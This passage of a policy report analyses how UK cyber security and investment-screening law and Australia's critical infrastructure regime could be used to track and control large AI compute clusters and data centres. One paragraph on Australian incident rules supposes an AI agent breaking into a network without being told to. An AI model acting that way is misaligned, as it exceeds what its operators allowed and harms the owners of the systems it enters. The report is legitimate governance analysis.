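In other respects Sobel's power was narrower than the government's. Like Part 4, it required a compromise of a relevant system, but an AI system also had to have caused or contributed to the compromise, and the risk had to be catastrophic. The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The power would therefore generally not have covered models still in training or used only internally by their developer, although some of the most serious scenarios involve unreleased models.

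MPs debated the proposal on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's record. The Bill had 61 clauses both when ministers introduced it and when peers were amending it that August, so the Commons evidently did not add Sobel's clause.

### The Bill's passage and the changes to it

At the Bill's second reading in January 2026, the minister Ian Murray justified adding large data centres by pointing to the patient records and bank details they hold. He defended leaving out other companies, even though cyberattacks had recently disrupted Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, arguing that private businesses should take responsibility for their own security. The Bill moved to a new parliamentary session in May, passed the Commons on 16 June and entered the Lords the next day.

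Foreign influence was one of the main points of dispute. According to the MP Valerie Vaz's summary of the June debate, MPs rejected a proposal for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77. They also voted on a register of foreign powers that threaten the country's critical computer systems, meant to guide the use of Part 4. The Lords later defeated the government on a register of hostile powers and on regular reviews. Such a register would name states but not the owners of individual data centres.

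The government made its own changes over the summer. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported in August that they included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, linked them to growing concern about attacks through suppliers. Part 4 as introduced would have let a minister stop an operator from installing particular goods, but only in response to a compromise or the threat of one. The August amendments added a separate "vendor-related" type of direction. They also widened the Bill's summary of Part 4 from threats involving computer systems to national security risks in general.

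If the government decided that a foreign maker's AI chips were unsafe, it might be able to use vendor directions to keep them out of regulated data centres. The directions would give it no influence over what people do with chips from approved suppliers.

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment directly addressing AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring. The government plans to consult industry before making secondary legislation, so companies do not yet know what they will have to do. Although the government would learn about an AI system after an incident, the amendment could become the Bill's most useful provision for AI oversight if the regulations require AI developers to explain what their systems did. If the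 regulations apply only to organisations that the Bill already regulates, a developer in rented space could again be left out.

The same package would limit information sharing with foreign authorities to those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The original Bill let regulators share information with bodies doing similar work in any country. The new limit would exclude Japan and Singapore, which both have their own rules for data centres or cloud services.

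In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee urged ministers to regulate more organisations and give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules.

Ministers had defended the narrow scope well before that report appeared. In July, according to Westminster Brief, the government told the Lords "We regulate only where we must" and described the NIS Regulations as a targeted way to protect the most essential services. This defence has some merit, because each new sector adds costs for companies and work for regulators. It answers the committee's point about resources less well, because Ofcom would be taking on an industry with no official register and will need engineers who can judge whether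 a large AI site is safe. A well-staffed Ofcom would help AI oversight a good deal more than extending the rules to carmakers and supermarkets, which would do little for it.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Commons' response on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on a text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become law. The data centre duties will start only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation. Operators will then have three months to register, so Ofcom is unlikely to have a complete list before spring 2027.

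### What the government would learn about an AI cluster

Suppose that the Bill is in force and an AI developer fills a 100 MW colocation site in the UK with its own chips. The site's capacity is 100 times the threshold, so Ofcom should soon know that the site's operator exists. Ofcom would not automatically learn where the site is, but it could find out by sending an information notice, a written demand, to the operator or anyone else likely to know. It could also publish a general demand addressed to a category of companies. Ofcom could easily justify asking about location and capacity because it needs them to decide whom it regulates.

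Every year, the regulators must send their list of operators to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. Ofcom may also pass information to the Secretary of State to help assess the country's data centre capacity. Together, these provisions could give the government its first reliable map of large data centres.

The basic registration details would give Ofcom the names of an operator's directors, but not its shareholders or parent companies. Ministers could not use these details alone to count the regulated organisations that foreign states own in whole or in part, as one proposal in the June debate would have required.

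Operators would not have to declare their chips. Ofcom can demand only the information it reasonably needs for its work on security and continuity under the Regulations. It could justify asking about cooling and power per rack, and the answers would show whether a site probably holds AI hardware. An exact count of chips by model would be harder to justify.

The Secretary of State would have a better way to get information when deciding whether to issue a national security direction. The minister could require it from any person, including a tenant that the Bill does not otherwise regulate, and could make that person compile records that do not yet exist. In an emergency, the minister could use this power to obtain an inventory of the chips, the names of the users and a description of the training run. But the minister could use it only when considering a direction, so it would not support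 routine monitoring of AI developers.

Outside such an emergency, the government would learn little about who uses the cluster. The colocation company would know its tenant's name but would not have to report it, and it might know nothing about the tenant's own customers. The Bill has no know-your-customer rule, and its ordinary duties do not require anyone to report what a cluster is computing.

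Ofcom could order interim security measures and impose fines if the operator broke its duties. To stop the developer's work on national security grounds, the minister would have to issue a direction, probably to the colocation company.

Ministers could close some of these gaps without another Act. The Bill would let them make regulations that require regulated organisations to report further matters and that extend the regime to other activities essential to the economy or daily life. Running a widely used AI service might soon qualify, but it would be harder to argue that training an unreleased model does. Both Houses would have to approve such regulations, and every new requirement would have to serve the Bill's purpose of reducing compromises of computer systems and the harm they cause. Ministers could perhaps justify a duty to report the number of AI chips at a site as a security measure,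 since the chips are valuable and attract thieves and spies, but a duty to report every large training run would be much harder to justify that way.

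## UK investment screening under the National Security and Investment Act

Ofcom's list of operators under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would include each operator's directors but not its shareholders. Ownership falls under the UK's investment screening law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act), which came into force in January 2022. The Act applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers, unlike foreign investment review in Australia and Japan.

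The Investment Security Unit, a team of officials, handles the cases. Andy Burnham's new government announced on 21 July 2026 that the unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department, according to the law firm Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). A Secretary of State now makes the decisions, as the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Ultra Cyber Limited by Airbus Defence Limited* (2026) shows. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, made the earlier decisions described below.

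### How a review works

Regulations under the Act list activities in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including defence, energy, AI and data infrastructure. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before its holding of shares or votes in a business that carries out any of these activities in the UK rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%. An investor going from 30% to 45% crosses no threshold, so it does not have to notify. The thresholds roughly follow British company law, under which a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can block major changes to a company, one with more than 50% can win ordinary votes, and one with 75% can make major changes alone.

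Ministers can also "call in" deals for in-depth review when nobody has to notify them, such as the purchase of a 15% stake that gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. White & Case's *UK FDI*, a law firm's guide, explains that this power lasts for up to five years after a deal closes, so some buyers notify voluntarily to get an answer early. Once the government knows about a deal, it has six months to call it in.

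A notifiable deal that closes without approval is void, so the buyer does not own the shares. Fines alone might not deter a rich buyer, who could accept them as part of the price. Voiding the deal takes away what the buyer wanted and gives sellers and lenders their own reasons to insist on approval. A buyer who failed to notify can apply for retrospective validation, which makes the deal valid if the government has no objection.

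Closing a notifiable deal without approval is also an offence, punishable by a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The government has never imposed one. It found 42 potential offences in the year to March 2026 and accepted assurances that the companies would not do it again, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

A review starts when officials accept a notification as complete. They then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. If they call it in, they have a further 30 working days to assess it, which ministers can extend by 45 and then again with the buyer's agreement. The clock stops while officials wait for answers to formal information requests, so cases take longer than these limits imply. Clifford Chance puts the median time from notification to final order at 122 working days, or nearly six months.

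A final order is the binding decision that imposes conditions on a deal, blocks it or unwinds it after it has closed. Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025) describes how officials began looking into FTDI, a Glasgow chip designer, because they thought a particular Chinese company was buying it. In May 2023 they learned that a different buyer already had majority control. Ministers called the deal in that November, at the very end of the six months they had to do so, and a year later made a final order requiring the buyer to sell. The High Court upheld the order. The case shows that the government can undo a deal long after it closes, and that officials can be wrong for some time about who owns a sensitive company.

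### A fund buys 30% of a small data centre company

If an investment fund with no existing stake bought 30% of a company whose only business is a 600 kW colocation data centre, its holding would pass the 25% threshold for mandatory notification. The fund would have to notify only if the company also did listed work.

Under the rules still in force, whether the fund must notify the government depends mostly on the data centre's customers. The current definition of data infrastructure covers businesses that own, operate or manage infrastructure used to store, process or transmit digital data for listed public authorities. It also covers infrastructure through which public telecoms networks exchange traffic. If the 600 kW site serves only local firms and a few AI start-ups, the fund can buy its stake without notifying the government, though ministers could still call the deal in. If one customer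 is a listed public authority, the fund may have to notify.

Ministers confirmed a different approach on 12 March 2026 in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to a 2025 consultation. The new definition will cover all third-party operated data centres and certain cloud and managed service providers. Work for public authorities will move to a separate category, critical suppliers to government. The fund would then have to notify the government regardless of who the data centre's customers were, and it would not legally own its 30% stake if it went ahead without approval.

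The new rules are not yet law. Darren Jones, then the responsible minister, said in March that he intended to put the regulations before Parliament later in the year. On 14 July, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) still described this as an intention. In August, the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) advised clients that the existing requirements still applied. Ministers do not appear to have laid the regulations by early December 2026, so the fund's position still depends on the old definition.

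"Third-party operated" plainly includes colocation. On an ordinary reading, it excludes a data centre that a company runs only for itself, such as a bank's server hall or an AI developer's private training cluster. A cloud company's own data centres are harder to classify, because the company operates them itself but for outside customers. The company may be covered as one of the "certain" cloud providers, depending on how the final regulations describe them.

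### Why there is no size threshold

Several consultation respondents wanted a threshold so that buyers would not have to notify deals over data centres too minor to affect national security. The government rejected the proposal because a threshold might exclude a small data centre that does critical work. It might also let one buyer build a significant holding from many data centres that each fell below the threshold.

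Both reasons make sense for screening, which is concerned with what an owner could do with a site. It would be worrying if a hostile state bought a 200 kW hall that handles emergency calls. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, by contrast, starts at 1 MW because its duties are continuous and would be a heavy burden on a small firm, whereas a notification under the Act is needed only when a large stake changes hands. As a result, the Investment Security Unit could learn about the 600 kW site in the example while Ofcom had no record of it.

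For AI compute, the lack of a threshold makes little difference to the largest sites, since any plausible threshold would have included a 100 MW site. It may matter more for small clusters. Two current AI racks would fit in the 600 kW hall, and a group that wanted computing power without attracting attention could buy stakes in many such halls.

### AI developers and chip designers

AI has its own entry on the list, which currently covers companies that research, develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. In July 2025 the government proposed dropping companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes, and adding some kinds of AI development, including work that speeds up computation.

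Respondents said the draft was still too broad and would catch routine business activity, so the government agreed to narrow it. The revised entry will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems. It will exclude some routine modification and testing, as well as the use of AI licensed from someone else. A supermarket will not have to notify just because it uses a chatbot, but buying a large stake in a company developing advanced models in the UK should still require approval.

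Some respondents recommended thresholds based on computing power to reduce the number of notifications. In its consultation response, the government recorded the suggestion but did not adopt it or explain why. Such a threshold would also have made companies work out how much computing power they used, at least when someone wanted to buy them. There are decent arguments against using one for screening. A small model that tracks people through a city's cameras may be a bigger worry in the wrong hands than a large model that writes advertisements, and a threshold fixed in regulations would soon be out of date. The government's reasons would have been useful because the same question will come up in any future law on AI compute.

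The changes for chips, by contrast, widen what the rules cover. Semiconductors will get their own entry, which will absorb the existing one for computing hardware. The new entry will also cover advanced packaging (joining several chips into one component, which leading AI chips depend on) and more of the work of designing processors and memory. Respondents asked ministers to leave out mature technology, but ministers declined because chips have both military and civilian uses and many other critical technologies depend on them.

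These rules could stop a hostile buyer from taking over a British designer of AI chips, but they do not apply to a company merely because it owns chips. A firm that buys 10,000 processors and rents them out does not design semiconductors and may not create AI systems, in which case its sale would be notifiable only if the firm counted as data infrastructure. The definition of cloud providers in the final regulations therefore matters more for compute oversight than anything in the AI entry.

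### The figures for 2025–26

The government publishes annual figures for the 12 months to the end of March. The table compares the last two years, using numbers from Baker McKenzie, Goodwin and Clifford Chance.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Share of call-ins linked to data infrastructure | 11% | 30% |
| Share of call-ins linked to AI | 21% | 7% |
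| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Deals blocked or unwound | 1 | 1 |
| Working days to accept a mandatory notification | 7 | 11 |

Officials reviewed 1,220 notifications in 2025–26 and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%. They also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which they found by watching the market. Baker McKenzie reports that three of those six ended in final orders, so being found this way seems to be a bad sign for the buyer.

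Buyers linked to China accounted for 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins and three of the nine final orders. Buyers linked to the UK were involved in five of the nine. A deal with several buyers can count under more than one country.

Data infrastructure call-ins rose from about six to about 18. Baker McKenzie suggests that the government's focus on data centres in its industrial strategy may have caused the increase. This is possible, but the figures do not separate data centres from the rest of the category. The old definition applied throughout the year, so many of these companies may have been counted because they handled data for public bodies. One deal can also fall under several headings, so a defence contractor that stores government data would add to the data infrastructure total.

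### The data infrastructure orders

Three of the nine final orders were linked to data infrastructure. The government must publish a notice of each order, but the notices do not list the deal's sector. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), an updated list of the notices, appears to show eight for the year, one fewer than the orders made. Matching notices to sectors therefore takes some guesswork, but three are plausible candidates for the data infrastructure orders.

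The most likely candidate is the order on RETN, a telecoms network company, in the UK Government's *Acquisitions of interest in RETN Limited by Laviks Limited and Astern GmbH* (2025). Laviks took indirect control of all RETN's shares in April 2022, and on the same day Astern acquired an interest that let it influence the company's policy. More than three years later, ministers approved both acquisitions on the condition that RETN tell the Investment Security Unit about possible contracts with public authorities. Because the notice covers two acquisitions, officials may have counted it as two orders, which would explain the missing ninth notice.

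The recruitment company Investigo is another good candidate, and would complete the three if RETN counts twice. A Hong Kong company, Career International, raised its holding in Investigo to 75% or more, and ministers were concerned about access to personal information that Investigo held. According to the UK Government's *Acquisition of Investigo Limited by Career International AP (Hong Kong) Limited* (2025), ministers approved the deal on condition that the parties follow security and data-handling requirements.

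If RETN counts once, the remaining order could be the one in the UK Government's *Acquisition of a 75% shareholding in Fireblitz Extinguisher Limited* (2025), which concerns a maker of fire safety equipment and its sister company. Ministers worried that internet-connected devices sold by Fireblitz might one day collect data about people in the UK. They let Maple Armor keep its 75% stake but barred Fireblitz from developing its own connected devices. They also restricted which countries' companies it could work with or buy key components from, and who could see the data. This match is the weakest because a fire equipment maker is less clearly data infrastructure than a telecoms network is.

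None of the three notices mentions a data centre or AI chips, so these orders don't show that the UK already polices the ownership of AI compute. But ministers could adapt their conditions to the purchase of an AI data centre. They could require the operator to report new contracts with certain customers, much as RETN must report possible contracts with public authorities. They could also set security rules to protect the models stored on site, or restrict where the operator buys its equipment. Ministers would have to show that each condition was a necessary and proportionate response to a national security risk from the acquisition.

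### New buildings, leases and rented chips

The duty to notify applies to buying a stake in a legal entity. Ashurst's *Quickguide UK national security and investment control regime* confirms that the duty excludes "asset deals", in which someone buys property but not the company that owns it. A company that buys a field, builds a 500 MW data centre on it and fills it with its own chips therefore does not have to notify. Neither does an AI developer that leases a hall from a colocation operator or rents chips from a cloud provider.

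Ministers have a reserve power over assets. Lewis Silkin's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2023) lists land, movable physical property, and valuable information such as source code and designs as qualifying assets. Assets abroad can also qualify if someone uses them to supply customers in the UK. Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it or to direct how others use it. Ministers could therefore, in principle, call in the purchase of land for a data centre, the lease of a data hall or the purchase of chips.

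It is less clear whether the Act covers renting chips. A customer who pays a cloud provider by the hour is buying a service, and the provider keeps control of the machines. A developer with exclusive use of a whole cluster for five years has something much closer to a right over physical property. Ministers could make a reasonable case for calling in the five-year deal, but probably not the hourly one.

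The government has used its power over assets in other industries. The only deal it blocked in 2025–26 was a transfer of graphene technology from the British company Versarien to a joint venture with a Chinese firm. An earlier order concerned an 80 MW battery site that a company came to control through an electricity generation licence, so ministers have been willing to intervene over energy infrastructure even when nobody was buying a business. Using the power over an AI campus would be new but not unreasonable.

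The power to call in asset deals is still a poor way to keep track of new compute. Nobody has to report these deals, so officials must hear about them some other way. A large campus will show up in planning applications, but a lease or a chip order may leave no public record. Ministers have also said that they expect to call in assets much less often than companies. And the Act requires the national security risk to arise from someone gaining control, so ministers would struggle to argue that a trusted British company creates such a risk by buying more chips.

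Many new sites will come under the Act later, when their owners raise money. Because building at this scale is expensive, a developer may sell an infrastructure fund a large stake in the company that owns the site. If that company runs the data centre for outside customers, the new rules would require the fund to notify the government once its stake passed 25%. A large cloud company that pays for its own buildings would make no such sale, so ministers would tend to hear more about AI sites with outside investors than about those the richest companies own outright.

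### The complaint about too many notifications

Lawyers who advise on these deals have complained for years that the Act catches too much. Clifford Chance points out that final orders affected only 0.4% of notified deals in 2025–26, and that the UK receives far more notifications than other major countries with comparable regimes. Goodwin says the low rate of intervention may mean the rules are "overinclusive". Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act Annual Report 2025-26* links the volume of notifications to delays at the start of reviews, where officials now take 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven.

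The new data centre rules could make this worse. A few respondents said the government had underestimated how many extra notifications the rules would produce. The government replied that the available data made an accurate prediction difficult, so it would keep its original estimate and monitor the numbers. This answer is honest but weak, and the lack of a register is again the reason.

The government responds to the general complaint by saying that it clears most deals within 30 working days and is removing some low-risk ones from the system. It plans to exempt users of off-the-shelf AI and certain internal reorganisations, in which a company moves a subsidiary from one part of the group to another. The law firm Katten says observers nonetheless expect the reforms as a whole to increase the number of notifications.

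A low rate of final orders doesn't prove that screening is wasteful, because some buyers will avoid a deal they expect ministers to block. Goodwin itself offers this as another possible explanation for the low rate, though nobody can measure how often it happens. Adding colocation companies is likely to create only a modest burden. In 2023 DSIT estimated that there were about 170 of them, and only some will sell a large stake in any one year, whereas defence alone accounts for 58% of notifications. The burden from adding cloud and managed service providers is harder to estimate because there may be many more of them. A narrow definition of those providers would probably reduce the burden more than a size threshold for data centres would.

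Investors also complain about secrecy. The government has to publish information about a deal only if it makes a final order, and the law firm Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) notes that the annual report gives no reasons for individual call-ins. The defence think tank RUSI's commentary *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* describes a government pulled between protecting strategic industries and attracting foreign money. A few published examples of what worries ministers would help funds decide whether to finance British AI data centres.

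### What ministers could find out and order

The Act is most useful for finding out who owns a data centre. Katten says that officials typically require buyers to disclose the ultimate owners behind a deal. But the disclosure describes ownership on the date of the deal and can become outdated. A shareholder with a 30% stake could increase it to 50% without a new notification, and an operator that never sells a large stake may never have to disclose its owners.

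For the same reason, notifications cannot provide a full list of the country's data centres. The Investment Security Unit would accumulate files from them on companies that had changed hands, perhaps covering some small sites missing from every other official record. If the Unit and Ofcom shared their records, these files and Ofcom's list could together be quite informative.

The Act lets officials reviewing a deal demand the information they need for their assessment. For a large AI site, this could include the number and model of the chips, the main tenants and the length of their contracts, and the buyer could hardly object to such questions. But the government clears more than 95% of notified deals without calling them in, and it has no general duty or power to keep asking afterwards, so its records would not show a tenant who moved in a month after clearance. Only a condition in a final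 order could keep the information current, and ministers made nine final orders in 2025–26.

Ministers can stop a deal, and during a review they can make an interim order to prevent the parties from going ahead or sharing sensitive information. Blocking or unwinding a purchase determines who owns the data centre but does not shut down its computers. The Fireblitz order went further by prohibiting a business from developing a type of product. By analogy, ministers might let a buyer take over an AI data centre on condition that it never rents chips to a named company, or that it suspends a customer at the government's request. Such conditions would give ministers power over how compute is used, but only at recently bought sites and only if the purchase created the risk. Ministers would have no acquisition to review if a developer that had owned its cluster from the start began to train a dangerous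 model on it.

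## Australia's register of critical data storage and processing assets

Australia keeps a permanent register of who owns and controls its critical infrastructure. Anyone with a stake of 10% or more in an asset has to report it, name the investors behind them and update the entry within 30 days of a change. UK ministers, by contrast, tend to learn who owns a data centre when someone tries to buy a large part of it.

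The register comes from the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act), which the Department of Home Affairs administers. The Act's duties at first applied only to electricity, gas, water and ports, according to the department's *Exposure Draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 Explanatory Document* (2020). Parliament added data storage and processing in December 2021, along with sectors such as health and financial services. The Federal Register of Legislation's official text, *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), includes amendments up to June 2026.

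### A test based on customers

Whether a data centre is critical depends on whose data it handles. The SOCI Act has no threshold for size or electrical power. A facility or system is a "critical data storage or processing asset" if it meets four conditions:

1. A commercial provider of data storage or processing owns or operates it.
2. The provider uses it wholly or primarily to serve a government body (federal, state or territory), or the responsible entity for some other critical infrastructure asset.
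3. The service relates to business critical data.
4. The provider knows that it is using the asset in this way.

A responsible entity is the organisation that must meet the Act's duties for a particular asset. For a hospital with an intensive care unit, this is usually the operator. For a data storage asset, it is the provider. Business critical data means personal information about at least 20,000 people, or certain information about a critical infrastructure asset, such as details of research on it, the systems needed to run it, or plans for managing its risks.

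A 200 kW server hall that stores a state health department's patient records could therefore be critical even when a 500 MW AI campus is not.

A cluster that only trains AI for a foreign company would normally fall outside the test. If the company owns the cluster and trains its own models, it isn't providing a service to anyone, so it fails the first condition. If it rents space from a colocation operator, the operator is providing a service, but the customer is neither a government body nor a responsible entity. The training data may well contain personal information about more than 20,000 people, which would make it business critical data, but the test would still require one of those two kinds of customer.

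The answer could change once the company sold its models. If government departments used a chatbot to process citizens' records, the machines running it would be critical as long as the company used them mainly for that purpose. A cluster used for government work 5% of the time would not qualify.

The words "wholly or primarily" are hard to apply to data centres with many tenants. Government customers and critical infrastructure customers come under separate subsections, each with its own test. On a literal reading, a site that does 40% of its work for government and 40% for hospitals and electricity networks satisfies neither. A regulator could avoid this result by applying the test to a smaller unit, since the Act's definition of an asset includes a system, a computer or premises. One hall could then be critical and appear on the register without the AI chips in the next hall being included.

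The knowledge condition creates another gap, which the Act partly fills. If a responsible entity discovers that a commercial provider is handling its business critical data, the entity must take reasonable steps to tell the provider. That section does not place the same duty on government departments, although a department would presumably tell the provider in the contract.

The minister can also designate assets that fail the test as critical, either by listing them in rules or by privately declaring a single asset. In both cases the asset must relate to one of the Act's 11 sectors and be critical to national security, defence or the country's social or economic stability. A colocation site plainly relates to the data storage or processing sector, but a developer's private training cluster may not, because the Act defines that sector as the business of providing such services.

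The minister can make a private declaration only if it would be risky for the public to know that the asset is critical. Revealing such a declaration without authority can be an offence punishable by two years in prison, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular AI site is already covered.

### What owners and operators must report

The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre, part of the Department of Home Affairs, maintains the register, according to its guide *Registering a Critical Infrastructure Asset*. Ministers make rules that set which classes of asset must be registered, and they have included data storage and processing.

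The responsible entity supplies "operational information", which includes the asset's location, the area it serves, the names and home countries of the companies that run it, and the chief executive's citizenship. The entity must also describe the arrangements under which each operator works. The Act's list does not include electrical capacity, the number or type of chips, or the names of customers.

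An investor is a direct interest holder if it and its associates together hold at least 10% of the asset, or if a smaller interest lets it influence or control the asset. Each direct interest holder must supply "interest and control information", which includes the size of its stake, any power to appoint people or shape major decisions, and whether anyone it has appointed to the governing body can directly access the systems that run the asset.

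Investors must also name everyone above them who can influence or control them. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a data centre, a holding company owns 10% of the fund, and a third investor owns 10% of the holding company. The third investor's indirect share is 0.1%, but the fund still has to name it and report its country. This is far better for tracing foreign influence than the UK Bill's list of directors.

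A bank does not have to report an interest that it holds only as security for a loan, even after it has enforced the security. An investor is also excused from providing information that it has made its best efforts to obtain but could not. This second exception is fair to an honest minority shareholder, but it could leave a gap in the register if an offshore trust refuses to name its beneficiaries.

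A newly critical asset has a six-month grace period before the first report is due. Anyone who becomes an owner or operator after the asset becomes critical must report by the end of that period or within 30 days of taking on that role, whichever is later. After that, changes must reach the department within 30 days.

The department cannot publish the register. It can share entries with federal ministers responsible for areas such as national security, defence, foreign investment and industry policy, and with their officials. Some state ministers, the police and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, can also receive them. Foreign governments are not among the permitted recipients, though ASD may use and disclose the information for its own functions. Allied governments would probably need a new legal basis to compare records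 of large AI clusters.

The department must report to Parliament each year on how many notifications it received, but not on how many assets are on the register. *The results are in* (Thomas, 2024), an article for a security company, reports that the entities responsible for 831 critical infrastructure assets had to submit annual risk reports for 2023–24. The figure gives a sense of scale, but the risk duties and the register do not cover exactly the same assets, and it does not show how many of the 831 were data centres.

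### Foreign investment review and the Global Switch case

The SOCI Act's definitions also help determine which foreign investments need approval. Under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, a foreign investor generally needs the Treasurer's permission before taking a direct interest, usually 10%, in a "national security business", whatever the price. Responsible entities and direct interest holders under the SOCI Act count as national security businesses. A foreign company also needs permission to start one.

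Investment in a data centre that mainly serves government agencies is therefore subject to review at a much lower stake than the UK's 25%. A data centre that trains AI for a private company is not a national security business on this ground, but investment in it may still go to the Treasurer for other reasons, such as a foreign company buying vacant land or the investor being a foreign state.

Home Affairs may in turn give register entries to the minister responsible for foreign investment, so officials considering a new investor can see who already has a stake.

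The best-known Australian dispute over data centre ownership began before the SOCI Act. Global Switch, a London company, ran a data centre in Sydney where the Defence department kept some of its data. In December 2016 a group of Chinese investors bought 49% of the company. The following year Defence decided to move its data out by 2020, but the move took longer than planned.

Defence could respond only as a customer, by moving its data elsewhere. Moving sensitive systems is slow, and in the meantime the data stayed in a building whose part-owners the government did not trust. Under today's rules, the investors would probably have needed approval before buying in, if the site or Defence's part of it met the test for a critical asset. The Treasurer could then have blocked the deal or attached conditions.

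The register would have helped less in the Global Switch case, because the sale was public knowledge. It is more useful when an owner quietly transfers a stake in a company several levels above the data centre's operator in the ownership chain.

### Incident reports and risk programmes

Ministers have also applied the Act's duties on incident reporting and risk management to critical data storage and processing assets.

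The responsible entity must report a cyber security incident within 12 hours of becoming aware that it is having a significant impact on the asset's availability. An impact is significant if the asset provides or supports essential goods or services and the incident has materially disrupted them, or in any other circumstances set out in ministers' rules. Less serious incidents, including imminent ones and those that affect only the confidentiality of data, must be reported within 72 hours. Reports go to ASD unless ministers name another body.

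A cyber security incident must involve unauthorised access, modification or impairment. If a data centre's cooling failed in a heatwave, nothing unauthorised would have happened, so neither reporting deadline would apply, whereas the UK Bill would require the failure to be reported.

The Act defines access as unauthorised when "the person is not entitled" to cause it, which may be hard to apply to AI agents. If an agent broke into a network without being told to, the company running it could argue that no person had caused the access. The better reading is probably that whoever ran the agent caused the access, but a company facing a 12-hour deadline should not have to settle that question first.

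The second duty is to adopt and follow a written risk management programme. It began on 17 February 2023 for the asset classes that ministers had listed, according to the Office of Impact Analysis, a government body that reviews regulation. The responsible entity must identify hazards that pose a material risk to the asset, then reduce the risks and their effects as far as reasonably practicable. The board must approve an annual report, due within 90 days of the end of the financial year. Companies with the highest certification under the federal government's data hosting scheme are exempt from the programme but must still report each year on any hazard that had a significant impact.

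The hazards a programme must cover include threats to the confidentiality of information stored in the asset. If an AI data centre became a critical asset, its responsible entity would therefore have to consider how someone might steal a model stored there.

Since December 2024, officials have also been able to order a company to change a seriously deficient programme. The deficiency must pose a material risk to national security, defence or the country's stability, and the company has 14 days to respond to the draft order.

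### The 2024 change for business critical data

*Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) made clear that a critical asset, such as a power station or hospital, can include computers that hold sensitive data but are separate from the ones running it. The amendment came into force on 20 December 2024.

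The responsible entity must own or operate the data storage system and use it in connection with the critical asset. The system must store or process business critical data, and some hazard must threaten both the system and the critical asset. An electricity company's customer database might qualify if a hacker could use the information in it to disrupt the network. The company would then have to include the database in its register entry, risk programme and incident reports.

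The amendment could cover some AI compute. If the electricity company built its own cluster to train a model on data about its network, the cluster could become part of the critical asset. A separate AI developer's cluster would not, because the responsible entity must own or operate the system. If the electricity company sent its data to an outside provider, the ordinary test for data storage assets would apply, including the requirement that the provider use the asset mainly for such customers.

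### Systems of national significance

The minister can privately declare a critical infrastructure asset to be a "system of national significance", taking into account the harm that a failure would cause and how far other critical assets depend on it. The asset must already be critical, so the minister would first have to bring an ordinary AI cluster under the Act, by rules or by a separate private declaration.

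After a declaration, the extra duties apply only if the Secretary, the top official at Home Affairs, imposes them by notice. The Secretary can require an incident response plan, a cyber security exercise or an assessment of the system's vulnerabilities, and can send officials to observe the exercise.

The Act's most interesting power for compute oversight lets the Secretary order a company to report "system information" to ASD, either through regular reports on a computer's operation or through reports whenever a particular kind of event occurs. If the company isn't technically capable of producing the reports, the Secretary can require it to install software that sends the information to ASD automatically. Each notice lasts up to 12 months, and the Secretary can issue another when it expires.

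In principle, this could give a government continuous data about a large cluster, such as how busy its processors are and when a large job starts. Few existing laws come as close to the monitoring that compute oversight proposals call for. But the information must help officials decide whether to use one of the Act's powers over that system, and it cannot include personal information. Officials could easily justify asking for signs of an intrusion. It would be harder to justify asking for a log of every training run, unless they could explain which power the log might lead them to use.

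### Demands, directions and intervention

The Secretary can demand information or documents relevant to the Act's powers or duties from the operator, responsible entity or direct interest holders of a critical asset. This could include a list of chips or tenants if officials were assessing a risk to national security. A company cannot refuse on the ground that the answer would incriminate it. The power covers only critical assets, so officials could not use it to ask an AI developer about a cluster to decide whether the minister should declare it critical.

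The minister can go further and order the same companies to do or stop doing something if there is a risk, connected with the asset's operation or service, of an act or omission "prejudicial to security". "Security" has the same meaning as in the law on ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and covers threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. Unlike a UK direction, the order can be made without a compromised computer system.

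Before using this power, the minister must have an adverse security assessment of the company and try to negotiate in good faith. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk, although one set of powers in foreign investment law may be disregarded. The company and the relevant state ministers normally have 28 days to comment. The minister could use the power to make a government data centre remove a tenant with links to a hostile intelligence service. It would not suit the case of a friendly developer training a dangerous model, and it applies only to critical assets.

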